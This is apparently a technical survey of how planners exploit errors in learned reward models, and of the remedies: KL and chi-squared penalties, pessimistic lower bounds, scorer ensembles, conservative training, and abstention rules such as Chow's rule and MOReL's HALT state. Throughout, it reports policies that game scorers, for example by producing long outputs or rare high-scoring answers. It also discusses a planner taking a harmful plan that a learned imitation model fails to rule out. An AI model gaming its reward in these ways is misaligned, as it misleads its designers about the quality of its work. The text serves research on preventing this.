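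In robot control, familiar actions are not enough either, because wind or a person's push may move the robot into a state that the data do not contain. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) added small random disturbances to recorded states and trained the policy to return from the disturbed states to states in the data. The training targets are the recorded next states, weighted by exp(α·V), the same exponential weighting as in the KL solution. Here V is a state's estimated value, and α sets how strongly the policy prefers valuable states. They prove that in recorded states the policy that best fits these targets takes only actions within the data's support.

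### Moving the proposer towards the planner

TD-MPC2, the robot controller that overestimates its proposer's returns, requires a different remedy. Its value function learns from the planner's actions, so the proposer is the one outside the data. Lin and colleagues therefore leave the planner as it is and train the proposer to resemble it. Their controller, TD-M(PC)², stores the bell-shaped distribution μ from which the planner took each action. It then trains the proposer to minimise

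L = −E[ Q(s, a) − α·log π_ref(a|s) + κ·log μ(a|s) ]

where the actions a come from the proposer. The Q term favours actions with a high estimated value, and the α term keeps the proposer's actions varied. The κ term favours actions that the planner was likely to take in the same state. When the value function next estimates what follows an action, it uses an action from the proposer, and that action is now more likely to resemble the recorded ones.

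LOOP, an earlier controller, constrained the planner to stay near the proposer. Lin and colleagues argue that this restricts exploration and wastes data, and note that LOOP performed worse than the original TD-MPC, which had no such constraint. A planner that stayed close to a poorly trained proposer would also record worse actions for both of them to learn from. Lin and colleagues' change makes the scorer more accurate with fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. But it places no new limit on the planner's search when the robot acts, so the planner can still exploit the scorer's remaining errors.

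Lin and colleagues report that their change more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return on a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Overestimation fell markedly on all four tasks where they measured it. On seven tasks from another benchmark, the average gain was slight and came mainly from three tasks with a simulated dog. On two tasks, they also tested a version without the Q term, in which the proposer only imitated recorded actions. It did nearly as well as the full version, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the proposer close to the data.

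Scores that Boyalakuntla and colleagues list in their own later comparison agree with this. TD-M(PC)² outscores TD-MPC2 on 16 of 17 tasks and reaches the benchmark's reference return on 8 of the 13 humanoid tasks, compared with 2 for TD-MPC2. On the sliding task it scores 902, compared with 210 for TD-MPC2. On the hurdles task it also scores higher, 199 to 86, but falls well short of the reference return of 700.

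### When errors have heavy tails

The best-known theoretical objection concerns KL penalties. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if the proposer's scores have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the proposer.

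A planner can copy the proposer nearly all the time and occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the proposer's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A score above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. If the planner raises this to one in 1,000, its average score rises by about 1.5, because such scores average 1,500, but its KL divergence from the proposer is only about 0.013. A higher t gives the same gain with an even smaller divergence.

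Now suppose that the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), which is not a heavy tail. Raising the probability of a score above 1,000 to one in 1,000 increases the average score by 1 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.99. A larger t doesn't help, because the probability falls so fast that the logarithm of the density ratio grows about as quickly as the score.

If large errors cause the heavy tail, the planner's true reward hardly changes, because the planner still copies the proposer in 99.9% of cases. But its score from the reward model looks excellent, and the designer can't detect the problem from the small KL divergence.

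One reply is that existing scorers do not seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A separate search for high-scoring strings found one rated 2.24, while the language model's own answers averaged 0.33. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as for best-of-N with 1.7 million draws. These reward models are small and now dated, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The test also measured the scores rather than their errors.

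A designer can also cap the score, which rules out heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can distort the objective. For example, if a trading program's recorded gains and losses were capped, a huge loss would lower its score no more than a loss at the cap. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. The scores in the worked example never exceed 1, and the KL planner still returns an odd answer half the time.

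Limiting the planner's χ² divergence from the proposer is a better defence. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the planner's average score can exceed the proposer's by at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proposer's scores. In the example with probability 1/t³, σ is 0.87, so a gain of 1.5 requires a χ² of at least 3, however large t is. The bound gives no protection if the tail is so heavy that σ is infinite. A quantilizer with a fixed q requires only that the proposer's average overestimate be finite, because the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most 1/q times the proposer's.

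But the quantilizer's q must not be too small. Kwa and colleagues also studied a planner that samples from all the proposer's answers above a score threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Under these assumptions, the expected true reward returns to the proposer's average as the threshold rises, because nearly all the very high scores are due to error.

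If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent, because Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation that this theorem would otherwise rule out. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed around 0, and the scorer is noisy for answers between −1 and 1 but exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors. Strong selection therefore brings the expected true reward back to 0, and a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

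### When the proposer is itself a learned model

The bound for quantilizers is only useful if the proposer rarely does anything harmful. This is plausible if the proposer is a trusted person. In practice, the proposer is usually a model that has learned to predict what such a person would do, and its predictions are least certain in situations the person has never faced. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL penalty relative to such a model becomes unreliable for controlling an advanced planner. They prove results of this kind for a Bayesian predictor, which considers many hypotheses about the person's behaviour and weighs them by the evidence.

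Suppose a new situation makes possible a harmful plan that the trusted person would never carry out. A planner that always chose this plan would have an infinite KL divergence from that person. But the predictor has no evidence about this situation and gives the plan a probability of one in 1,000, so the planner's divergence from the predictor is only log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35, so always choosing the plan beats following the proposer whenever the plan's score is more than 0.35 above the proposer's average.

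A chi-squared penalty with the same β would reduce the danger. Since no density ratio can exceed 21, the planner would choose the plan at most 2.1% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for a bad answer to a homework question, but hardly for a plan that does irreversible harm. No measure of distance can correct the predictor's error in treating the plan as something the person might do.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, but they trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. Their theoretical alternative replaces the rule in the paper's title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that uncertainty about whether the person would take an action counts against it. The old rule allowed the harmful plan, with a penalty, because there was a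 one-in-1,000 chance that the person would carry it out. The much larger chance that the person would refuse is now a reason to exclude it.

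## The case for lowering uncertain scores

A limit on distance from the proposer holds back every unusual answer, including the good ones. Supporters of pessimism would let the planner search at any distance, but lower each score by the amount it might be wrong. Suppose the designer has a function α(y) that is larger when r̂(y), the score of answer y, is more doubtful. The planner then picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, r̂(y) − α(y).

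### Why a lower bound protects the planner

Assume that the scorer's error on any answer y is at most α(y), so |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ α(y). Let ŷ be the planner's choice and y* any answer the designer would like it to match.

1. r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − α(ŷ), because the scorer overrates ŷ by at most α(ŷ).
2. r̂(ŷ) − α(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − α(y*), because ŷ has the highest lower bound.
3. r̂(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − α(y*), because the scorer underrates y* by at most α(y*).
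4. Together these give r*(ŷ) ≥ r*(y*) − 2α(y*).

The planner loses at most 2α(y*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the good answer. If it maximised r̂ alone, the same argument would give a loss of up to α(ŷ) + α(y*), and a strong search tends to find answers with a large α(ŷ). With the penalty, the bound of 2α(y*) holds however many answers the scorer overrates, and however badly, provided that α covers the error on each one.

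In the worked example from the first section, the smallest valid α is 1 for the odd answers and 0 for the rest. The lower bounds are 0 for the odd answers, and 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Best-of-N with these bounds has an expected true reward of 0.787 at N = 5 and 0.800 at N = 30, compared with 0.749 and 0.592 without them. With the bounds, the expected true reward never declines as N grows.

A valid α can still be useless. On a scale from 0 to 1, setting α = 1 for every answer is always valid, but it lowers all scores equally, so the ranking doesn't change. To be useful, α must also be small for good answers.

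The proof also needs α to be valid for every answer the planner could choose, because step 1 applies to the answer it chose. If α were only 0.1 for the odd answers, their lower bound would be 0.9 and the planner would pick one. Best-of-N needs a valid α only for the answers it draws. But if α is too small for one in 1,000 of the proposer's answers, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 draws will include at least one of them. A gradient search needs α to be valid for every action it can reach.

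This result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' lower bound on every planner's regret. Their bound applies when a planner has only the scorer's average error, whereas α gives information about individual answers. Without such information, pessimism may not be the best policy. In the earlier variant where the top-scoring 1% are either all real successes or all worthless, a valid α for them is 1, so the pessimistic planner always returns an answer worth 0.8. Its regret is 0.2 if the successes are real, while the best random mixture has a regret of at most 0.16.

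For a linear scorer, the designer can calculate α for score differences, since the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary answers bounds the error up to a constant. Miao and colleagues subtract such a distance from the score during reinforcement learning. They interpret the subtraction as pessimism because it penalises answers whose scores come from uncertain directions in the feature space. Neural scorers have no such formula, so designers either estimate α or train a scorer to give low ratings in the first place.

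### Several scorers and their lowest rating

An early way to estimate α was to train several scorers and measure their disagreement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic scores. With r̂₁ to r̂ₖ as the individual scorers, r̄ as their average and u as their variance,

worst-case score = min( r̂₁(y), …, r̂ₖ(y) )
variance-weighted score = r̄(y) − λ·u(y)

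The worst-case score avoids overrating an answer if at least one scorer doesn't overrate it. If four scorers rate an answer 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the worst-case score is 0.1. The variance-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 0.47, not much below the average of 0.55. If all four scorers rate a second answer 0.45, a planner using the worst-case score would prefer the second answer, while one using the variance-weighted score would still prefer the first.

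Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter proposer and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Their ensembles had five scorers that differed only in random seed. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500 and saw no over-optimisation with either pessimistic score, but the ensemble's plain average over-optimised when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter scorers, ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than single scorers did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

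Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic scores reduced it but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single scorer needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Pessimism therefore allowed a much weaker KL penalty in these tests.

Later evidence on ensembles is less encouraging. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. It adds that most organisations train only one reward model per domain because of the cost. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving's finding that disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their error. They attributed this partly to the models all being fine-tuned from one language model. Such models can share an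 error, and then neither pessimistic score detects it.

Researchers have since looked for more general ways to represent the uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates it with either an ensemble or prompts to a language model, and includes the estimate in policy optimisation. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and derives one effective reward from it. One of its two routes is distributionally robust optimisation, in which an imagined adversary changes the distribution p to a less favourable one, q, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between them. The standard solution for the lowest value the adversary can reach is

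effective reward = −τ·log E_p[ exp(−r/τ) ]

For a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the effective reward equals m − s²/(2τ), which is a variance-weighted score with λ = 1/(2τ). As τ approaches 0, the penalty on the adversary almost disappears and the effective reward approaches the lowest possible reward. For the four ratings above, it is 0.47 at τ = 1 and 0.11 at τ = 0.01. The two ensemble scores are therefore mild and extreme versions of the same calculation. But the formula is only as good as p. If p is concentrated on rewards that are too high for an answer, that answer gets a high effective reward at any moderate τ.

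### Training the scorer on what the search finds

A designer can also do without a separate α and train the scorer itself to be pessimistic. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed a method for choosing designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, from a fixed set of past experiments. Each recorded design y has a measured value v. During training, they start at recorded designs and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current scorer, which produces designs that the scorer may overrate. They then minimise

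½·E_data[ (r̂(y) − v)² ] + ω·( E_search[r̂(y)] − E_data[r̂(y)] )

The first term of the training loss fits the scorer to the measurements. The second, with weight ω, lowers the scores of designs found by the search and raises those of recorded designs, so that the scorer does not underrate everything.

To see how much the scores move, hold the search results fixed and suppose the scorer could set each design's score independently. Let p_data(y) and p_search(y) be the frequencies of a design in the data and among the search results. Setting the derivative to zero gives

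r̂(y) = v − ω·( p_search(y)/p_data(y) − 1 )

With ω = 0.1, the score of a design that is five times as common among the search results as in the data falls by 0.4. A recorded design that the search never reaches gains 0.1, so the scores are not lower bounds everywhere. Lowering the score of a design that is missing from the data would keep reducing the loss without limit. But a neural network cannot lower that score alone, because the scores of similar recorded designs would also fall and fit the measurements worse.

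The final search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training. Trabucco and colleagues match the step counts so that the planner stays in the region where training has made the scorer conservative. The proof requires validity wherever the planner goes, and matching the counts is a practical way to address this, although it depends on keeping the search as it was in training. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that the scorer does not overestimate values near the data.

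If ω is too small, the scorer can still overrate designs, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from the recorded designs. Trabucco and colleagues therefore limit the gap between the average scores of searched and recorded designs, and adjust ω during training to keep the gap within that limit. With normalised values, a limit of 0.5 worked for all continuous tasks and 2.0 for all discrete ones. The method was the best on four of seven tasks and overall performed 1.16 times as well as the best earlier method.

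They took the idea from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for value functions trained on recorded behaviour. In its basic form, the loss is

½·E_data[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ] + ω·( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)] )

The target is the usual value-function target. The distribution μ selects actions in recorded states, typically those that the policy being trained would favour. Lowering these actions' values matters more here than for a single design, because an overestimate for an action missing from the recorded data would otherwise enter the targets of earlier steps.

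Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the same principle to language models with a method called PET. They first train an ordinary reward model. Then they repeatedly draw n answers from the proposer, take the one that the current scorer rates highest, and adjust the scorer to reduce

E[ r̂(winning answer) ] − E[ r̂(reference answer) ] + β·(preference loss)

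The difference between the first two terms matters because preference data determine only differences between scores. The preference loss, with weight β, keeps the scorer consistent with the data. Without it, the scorer could lower every winner's score, however good the answer. Using best-of-n as the planner also simplifies training, because it finds the highest-rated of the drawn answers for any scorer, without training a second model to exploit the scorer.

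On TL;DR, a standard test of summarising online posts, best-of-n beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time with the ordinary scorer and 39.2% with PET. Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning without any KL penalty. The resulting policy moved far from the data distribution but generally matched or beat several established methods. In their view, a KL penalty is too weak for some policies and too strict for others, because distance is a poor guide to whether the scorer overrates a policy's answers.

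PET's guarantee has the same form as the four-step proof. Best-of-n with the pessimistic scorer does about as well as best-of-n with any other scorer, if the data cover the answers the other scorer would choose. PET isn't guaranteed to match a policy whose good answers are missing from the data.

A designer can also make a scorer more cautious by choosing training examples that partly control how it rates unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct. Familiar questions came with an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers. For unfamiliar questions, which required knowledge the base model lacked, one scorer was trained only on correct answers and another only on incorrect ones. As new questions became less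 familiar, the first scorer's ratings moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0. Kang and colleagues used this effect to train scorers that avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and report that language models trained with them wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

### Pessimism about comparisons

Some systems learn a preference model, which gives the probability that one answer beats another, instead of a score for each answer. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism can go wrong with preference models. A natural pessimistic approach is to choose the policy whose worst-case chance of winning is highest, over all opponents and all preference models that fit the data.

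Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C. In the data, A always beats B, and C is never compared with either. A sensible planner would return A. A pessimistic planner returns C with probability q and A otherwise, and chooses q to maximise its worst-case chance of winning. Against an opponent that plays C, the worst case is that C always beats A. The planner then wins only when it also plays C, and only half of those times, so its chance of winning is q/2. Against an opponent that plays A, the worst case is that A always beats C, and the planner's chance of winning is (1 − q)/2. The lower of these two chances is highest at q = ½, so the pessimistic planner returns C half the time, even though C has never been tested.

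Gupta and colleagues fix this by allowing the opponent only answers that the data cover. The planner then has no reason to hedge against C and always returns A. For a coverage limit Κ, they prove that their policy beats any covered policy with probability at least

½ − 2·√(Κ·ε)

where ε limits how much the plausible preference models disagree, on average, about pairs from the data. With Κ = 4 and ε = 0.0025, the policy wins at least 30% of the time. As with y* in the basic proof, the guarantee applies only to competitors that the data describe well.

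Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O, trains a policy and a preference model against each other. The policy learns to win more comparisons, while the preference model learns to minimise the policy's estimated chance of winning and still stay close to its original predictions on the data. A simpler version, PRPO, does this with a reward model. In the language-model tests, they left out the term that ties the opponent to the data because the starting model was similar to the source of the data. Those tests therefore support the adversarial training more directly than the restriction on opponents.

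Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was the judge. On summarisation, P3O beat direct preference optimisation in 65% of comparisons and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in 63%. REINFORCE produced much longer summaries than those in the data, even though it stayed closer to the starting model in KL divergence than P3O did. This is good evidence that staying close to the proposer does not prevent a planner from exploiting a scorer's bias towards long outputs.

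In a test of helpful conversation, P3O won only 33% of comparisons with Nash-EMA, which also uses a preference model but without pessimism. Nash-EMA's answers were roughly 40 to 50% longer than P3O's, and more than half were lists. When Gupta and colleagues asked the judge to value concise answers as well as helpful ones, P3O did far better. The result evidently depends on what the judge is told to value, and these tests cannot show which answers people would prefer.

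### A penalty on prediction error

*From Curiosity to Caution* estimates uncertainty for a single existing scorer without retraining it. The method, called caution, penalises the feature-prediction error described earlier. Let T(y) be the output of the scorer's first layers, which form the target network, and P(y) the predictor's imitation of it. The planner draws N answers and returns the one with the highest

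r̂(y) − λ·‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

The main argument for lowering uncertain scores instead of using Huang and colleagues' chi-squared regularisation is that limiting the planner's distribution holds back all unusual answers, whether or not the scorer misjudges them. The penalty also takes little computation, about as much as the score itself.

The paper's theoretical case for caution uses a simplified linear model in which each answer is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward depends only on features in a subspace V. The scorer handles these correctly but also rewards irrelevant features outside V. If the standard deviation of this error is ρ times that of the true reward, plain best-of-N obtains a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the reward of the best answer drawn, or 71% at ρ = 1.

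The best answer's expected reward grows as √(log N), so the loss from plain best-of-N grows at the same rate. The paper bounds the pessimistic planner's loss by following the basic proof, with the best of the N answers as y*. That answer is the best because of its features in V, which are independent of the irrelevant features. Its uncertainty therefore stays the same on average as N grows, and so does the bound on the loss.

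For example, let the true reward and the error each depend on one feature with a standard deviation of 1, and let α be the size of the irrelevant feature. With λ = 1, the pessimistic planner loses at most 0.80 on average at any N. Plain best-of-N loses 0.73 at N = 100 and 1.13 at N = 10,000, so pessimism is guaranteed to do better from about N = 200. The true reward of plain best-of-N still rises with N in this model, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The theorem therefore shows that pessimism gains more from a larger search, but it doesn't cover cases where true reward declines.

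The theorem assumes that the predictor's training data contain no variation in the irrelevant features, so the predictor never learns how the target responds to them and its error can be used to detect them. In the experiments, however, the predictor was trained on the proposer's own answers, which may well contain the features that mislead the scorer. The theorem also uses a random target network and the unsquared error, while the experiments use the scorer's layers and the squared error.

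The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the proposer and a small open reward model, OASST, as the scorer. The predictor learned from up to 5,000 answers to GSM8K training problems. The tests used new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

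| Ranking method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but its own figures show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. The benefit did not depend on one exact penalty strength. The experiments treat λ as a mixing weight, where 0 means the score alone and 1 the penalty alone, and values of 0.6 and 0.8 gave a final accuracy of 80.2% and 81.0%. At 0.2 it was only 72.5%. (The paper's description of its settings gives λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main GSM8K result is much closer to what 0.8 produced.)

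Predictors with the scorer's full architecture had about half the imitation error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. The paper explains that a powerful predictor also learns to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. With a random target network, as in the theorem, final accuracy never exceeded 74.9%. The scorer's own features therefore seem essential in practice, for reasons the theorem does not capture.

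### When the penalty works better alone

On both harder tests, the planner did best when it ignored the score and returned the answer with the lowest prediction error. The paper's explanation is that misleading patterns dominate the score on problems much harder than those the scorer was trained on, while the penalty still favours familiar-looking answers.

A low prediction error was itself a sign of a correct answer, so the penalty did more than cancel the scorer's influence. Accuracy with the score alone never exceeded 17.3% at any N, including N = 1, where all three methods return a random answer because there is nothing to rank. A random answer is therefore correct at most about 17.3% of the time, while the penalty alone reached 22.1% accuracy at N = 512.

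The lower-bound argument doesn't predict this. A small α means that an answer's score is reliable, whether it is high or low. One likely reason is formatting. GSM8K prompts ask for the final number after a special marker, and the paper notes that the penalty can filter out answers that ignore this instruction. In one of its examples, the answer that the scorer ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and badly formatted. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. If formatting also affects which BIG-Bench Hard answers count as correct, a simple format check might achieve much of the same gain. Comparing the two would show how much the penalty detects besides formatting.

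The combined score is a more direct test of pessimism, and its fall from 18.5% to 11.0% suggests that the penalty was too small for the scorer's errors on BIG-Bench Hard. As the planner drew more answers, it kept finding some whose inflated scores outweighed their penalties. A larger λ would probably have helped, but the designer would need labelled answers from the new tasks to know that. In the experiments, λ was chosen for its effect on accuracy, without checking whether r̂ − λα was below the true reward, so the penalised score is better described as an improved ranking than as a proven lower bound.

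## The case for abstaining

A planner that maximises lower bounds always returns one of its candidates, even when all their scores are unreliable. Suppose three candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each score could be wrong by up to 0.6, and the designer has a fallback action that is certainly worth 0.5. The lower bounds are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the planner returns the first candidate, which may be worth only 0.3. Supporters of abstention would take the fallback, because they think a planner should not act on a ranking if the scorer is unreliable on the candidates being ranked.

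A designer can combine the two approaches by treating the fallback as another candidate with a known value v₀. The planner then acts only if the highest lower bound exceeds v₀. If the bounds are valid, the true reward cannot fall below v₀. In the worked example from the first section, the better ordinary answers keep a lower bound of 0.8, so abstaining would waste a good answer if v₀ is below 0.8.

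### Four ways to abstain

Stopping is safe only if nothing bad happens while the system does nothing. A program that drafts emails can safely stop at any time, but a humanoid robot that stops mid-stride will probably fall over.

A fallback action has to be acceptable in the situation that made the planner abstain, which is often an unusual one. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes a fallback for a particle accelerator in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A separate network compresses each measured beam profile into three numbers, and if these are too far from those of ordinary profiles, a slower controller takes over. The slower controller adjusts the magnets according to the measured beam quality and needs no model of the accelerator, so it can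 still work when a magnet has moved.

When Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet in simulation, the Mahalanobis distance rose from 2–4 to 5–6. The detector detected the change, but their results don't show whether switching controllers improved the beam. They acknowledge that the fallback can be slow with many magnets and may settle on a poor setting.

Asking a person is safe if the person answers in time and judges the case well. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. Letting the person choose the action is therefore safer than asking them to approve the planner's choice.

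Returning an ordinary sample from the proposer removes the effect of the search. In the worked example, such a sample has an expected true reward of 0.594, compared with 0.293 for best-of-100. The planner has to pick the sample at random rather than take the runner-up, because the same search selected the runner-up. Returning a random sample is safe if the designer would be content to run the proposer on its own, but not if the proposer sometimes causes serious harm or faces a situation it never learned to handle.

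### Chow's rule

Whether to abstain depends on how much the planner could gain or lose by acting. Let e be the chance that its chosen action is bad. A good action is worth G more than the fallback, and a bad one is worth L less. Acting pays only if the expected gain is positive:

(1 − e)·G − e·L > 0,  which gives  e < G/(G + L)

This is Chow's rule, after C.-K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the same threshold as the extra cost of abstaining rather than being right, divided by the extra cost of being wrong rather than right. Here, these extra costs are G and G + L, respectively.

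In the worked example, suppose the fallback is an ordinary sample from the proposer, worth 0.594 on average. An answer worth 0.8 gains 0.206 over the fallback, and an odd answer loses 0.594. The planner should therefore act only if the chance of an odd answer is below 0.206/0.8, or 25.8%. Best-of-5 returns an odd answer 4.9% of the time, so the planner should use its choice. Best-of-30 returns one 26.0% of the time, so the planner should abstain.

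The e in the formula must be the error rate of the planner's choices, because using the proposer's 1% rate would let the planner act at every N.

If errors are very harmful, the threshold becomes strict. A robot that gains 1 by completing a movement and loses 99 by breaking its arm should act only if the chance of breakage is below 1%. The penalty for abstaining can also vary between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), on a scale where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none. The planner should then act if the chance of being right exceeds 1 − c(x). c(x) is small for a robot arm above an empty table, so the planner can abstain often, but it is large for a humanoid in mid-stride.

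With c = 0.2, the planner only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above 80%, not the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that chance is 88% or 96%.

Chow's rule can be hard to apply because it assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities contain large errors. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the optimal decision through the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones, so calculating it also requires knowing the true probabilities. A scorer's estimates of e are least trustworthy far from its training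 data, where the planner most needs them.

### Halting inside an imagined plan

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, built abstention into the planning of robots that learn from recorded data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the canonical method among those that penalise a learned model's predictions outside the data. The method learns a model P̂ that predicts the next state from the current state s and action a. A detector then sorts state-action pairs into two groups:

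known, if the designer can guarantee that P̂(·|s, a) is within η of the true probabilities
unknown, otherwise

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its true probability. A pair can be unknown even if the model predicts it accurately, because the designer may be unable to guarantee that accuracy.

In the model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the planner can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. With rewards between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100. Suppose a plan is predicted to earn the maximum reward at every step but begins with an unknown pair. The planner values it at 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98. A plan that earns 0.1 per step and uses only known pairs has a value of 10, so the planner prefers it.

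HALT makes the model's estimate of a policy close to a lower bound. If the designer knows the starting states, rewards lie between −R and R, and κ = R, then for every policy

value in the model ≤ true value + 2γRη/(1 − γ)²

This holds for any policy a search might find, provided the detector is right about every known pair. But the detector has to be very strict. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from −100 to 100. The overestimate can reach 19.8 at η = 0.001 and 198 at η = 0.01. The guarantee at η = 0.01 is almost worthless because 198 is nearly the full width of the range.

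HALT also has a cost, which depends on how soon the best policy would do something unknown. Let T be the number of steps before that happens. If η is negligible and the planner finds the best policy in its model, its loss is at most

2R/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T]

With the same R and γ, the limit is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from the recorded data has a worst-case loss of this kind, up to a logarithmic factor.

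In practice, they trained four networks to predict the next state and counted a pair as unknown if any two predictions differed by more than a set threshold. Because the networks can make the same mistake, the theorem does not strictly cover this version.

They tested the planner with HALT on 20 combinations of simulated robots and datasets. It had the best average return in 12, while the next best method led in 5. The comparison with the same planner without HALT is more relevant. Without HALT, the planner did well at first, but on three of the four robots its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement. With HALT, the return rose almost steadily, and the return predicted by the model never greatly exceeded the real one. This is good evidence that the detector kept working during the search in these tasks. But HALT can't make up for poor data. A hopping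 robot's return was 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from random actions.

Kidambi and colleagues assumed that the planner is given the reward function and learns only how the environment responds to its actions, so their experiments do not test a learned scorer. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward.

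HALT exists only inside the model. It trains the robot to avoid unknown situations but doesn't specify what to do if the robot enters one anyway, so the designer still has to choose a response. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that ends an imagined plan at the first unfamiliar step and assigns a reward of 0 from then on. Zero is a cautious value only when ordinary rewards are positive. If every step has a negative reward, as it does for a robot that has to reach a goal quickly, the planner would have an incentive to end the plan early.

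### A scorer that can reject every candidate

An ordinary reward model cannot tell the planner that all the candidates are bad, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the scale a fixed zero by letting the people who compare answers reject all of them. Economists who model consumer choice call this an outside option. With J answers on offer,

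P(choose answer i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))
P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

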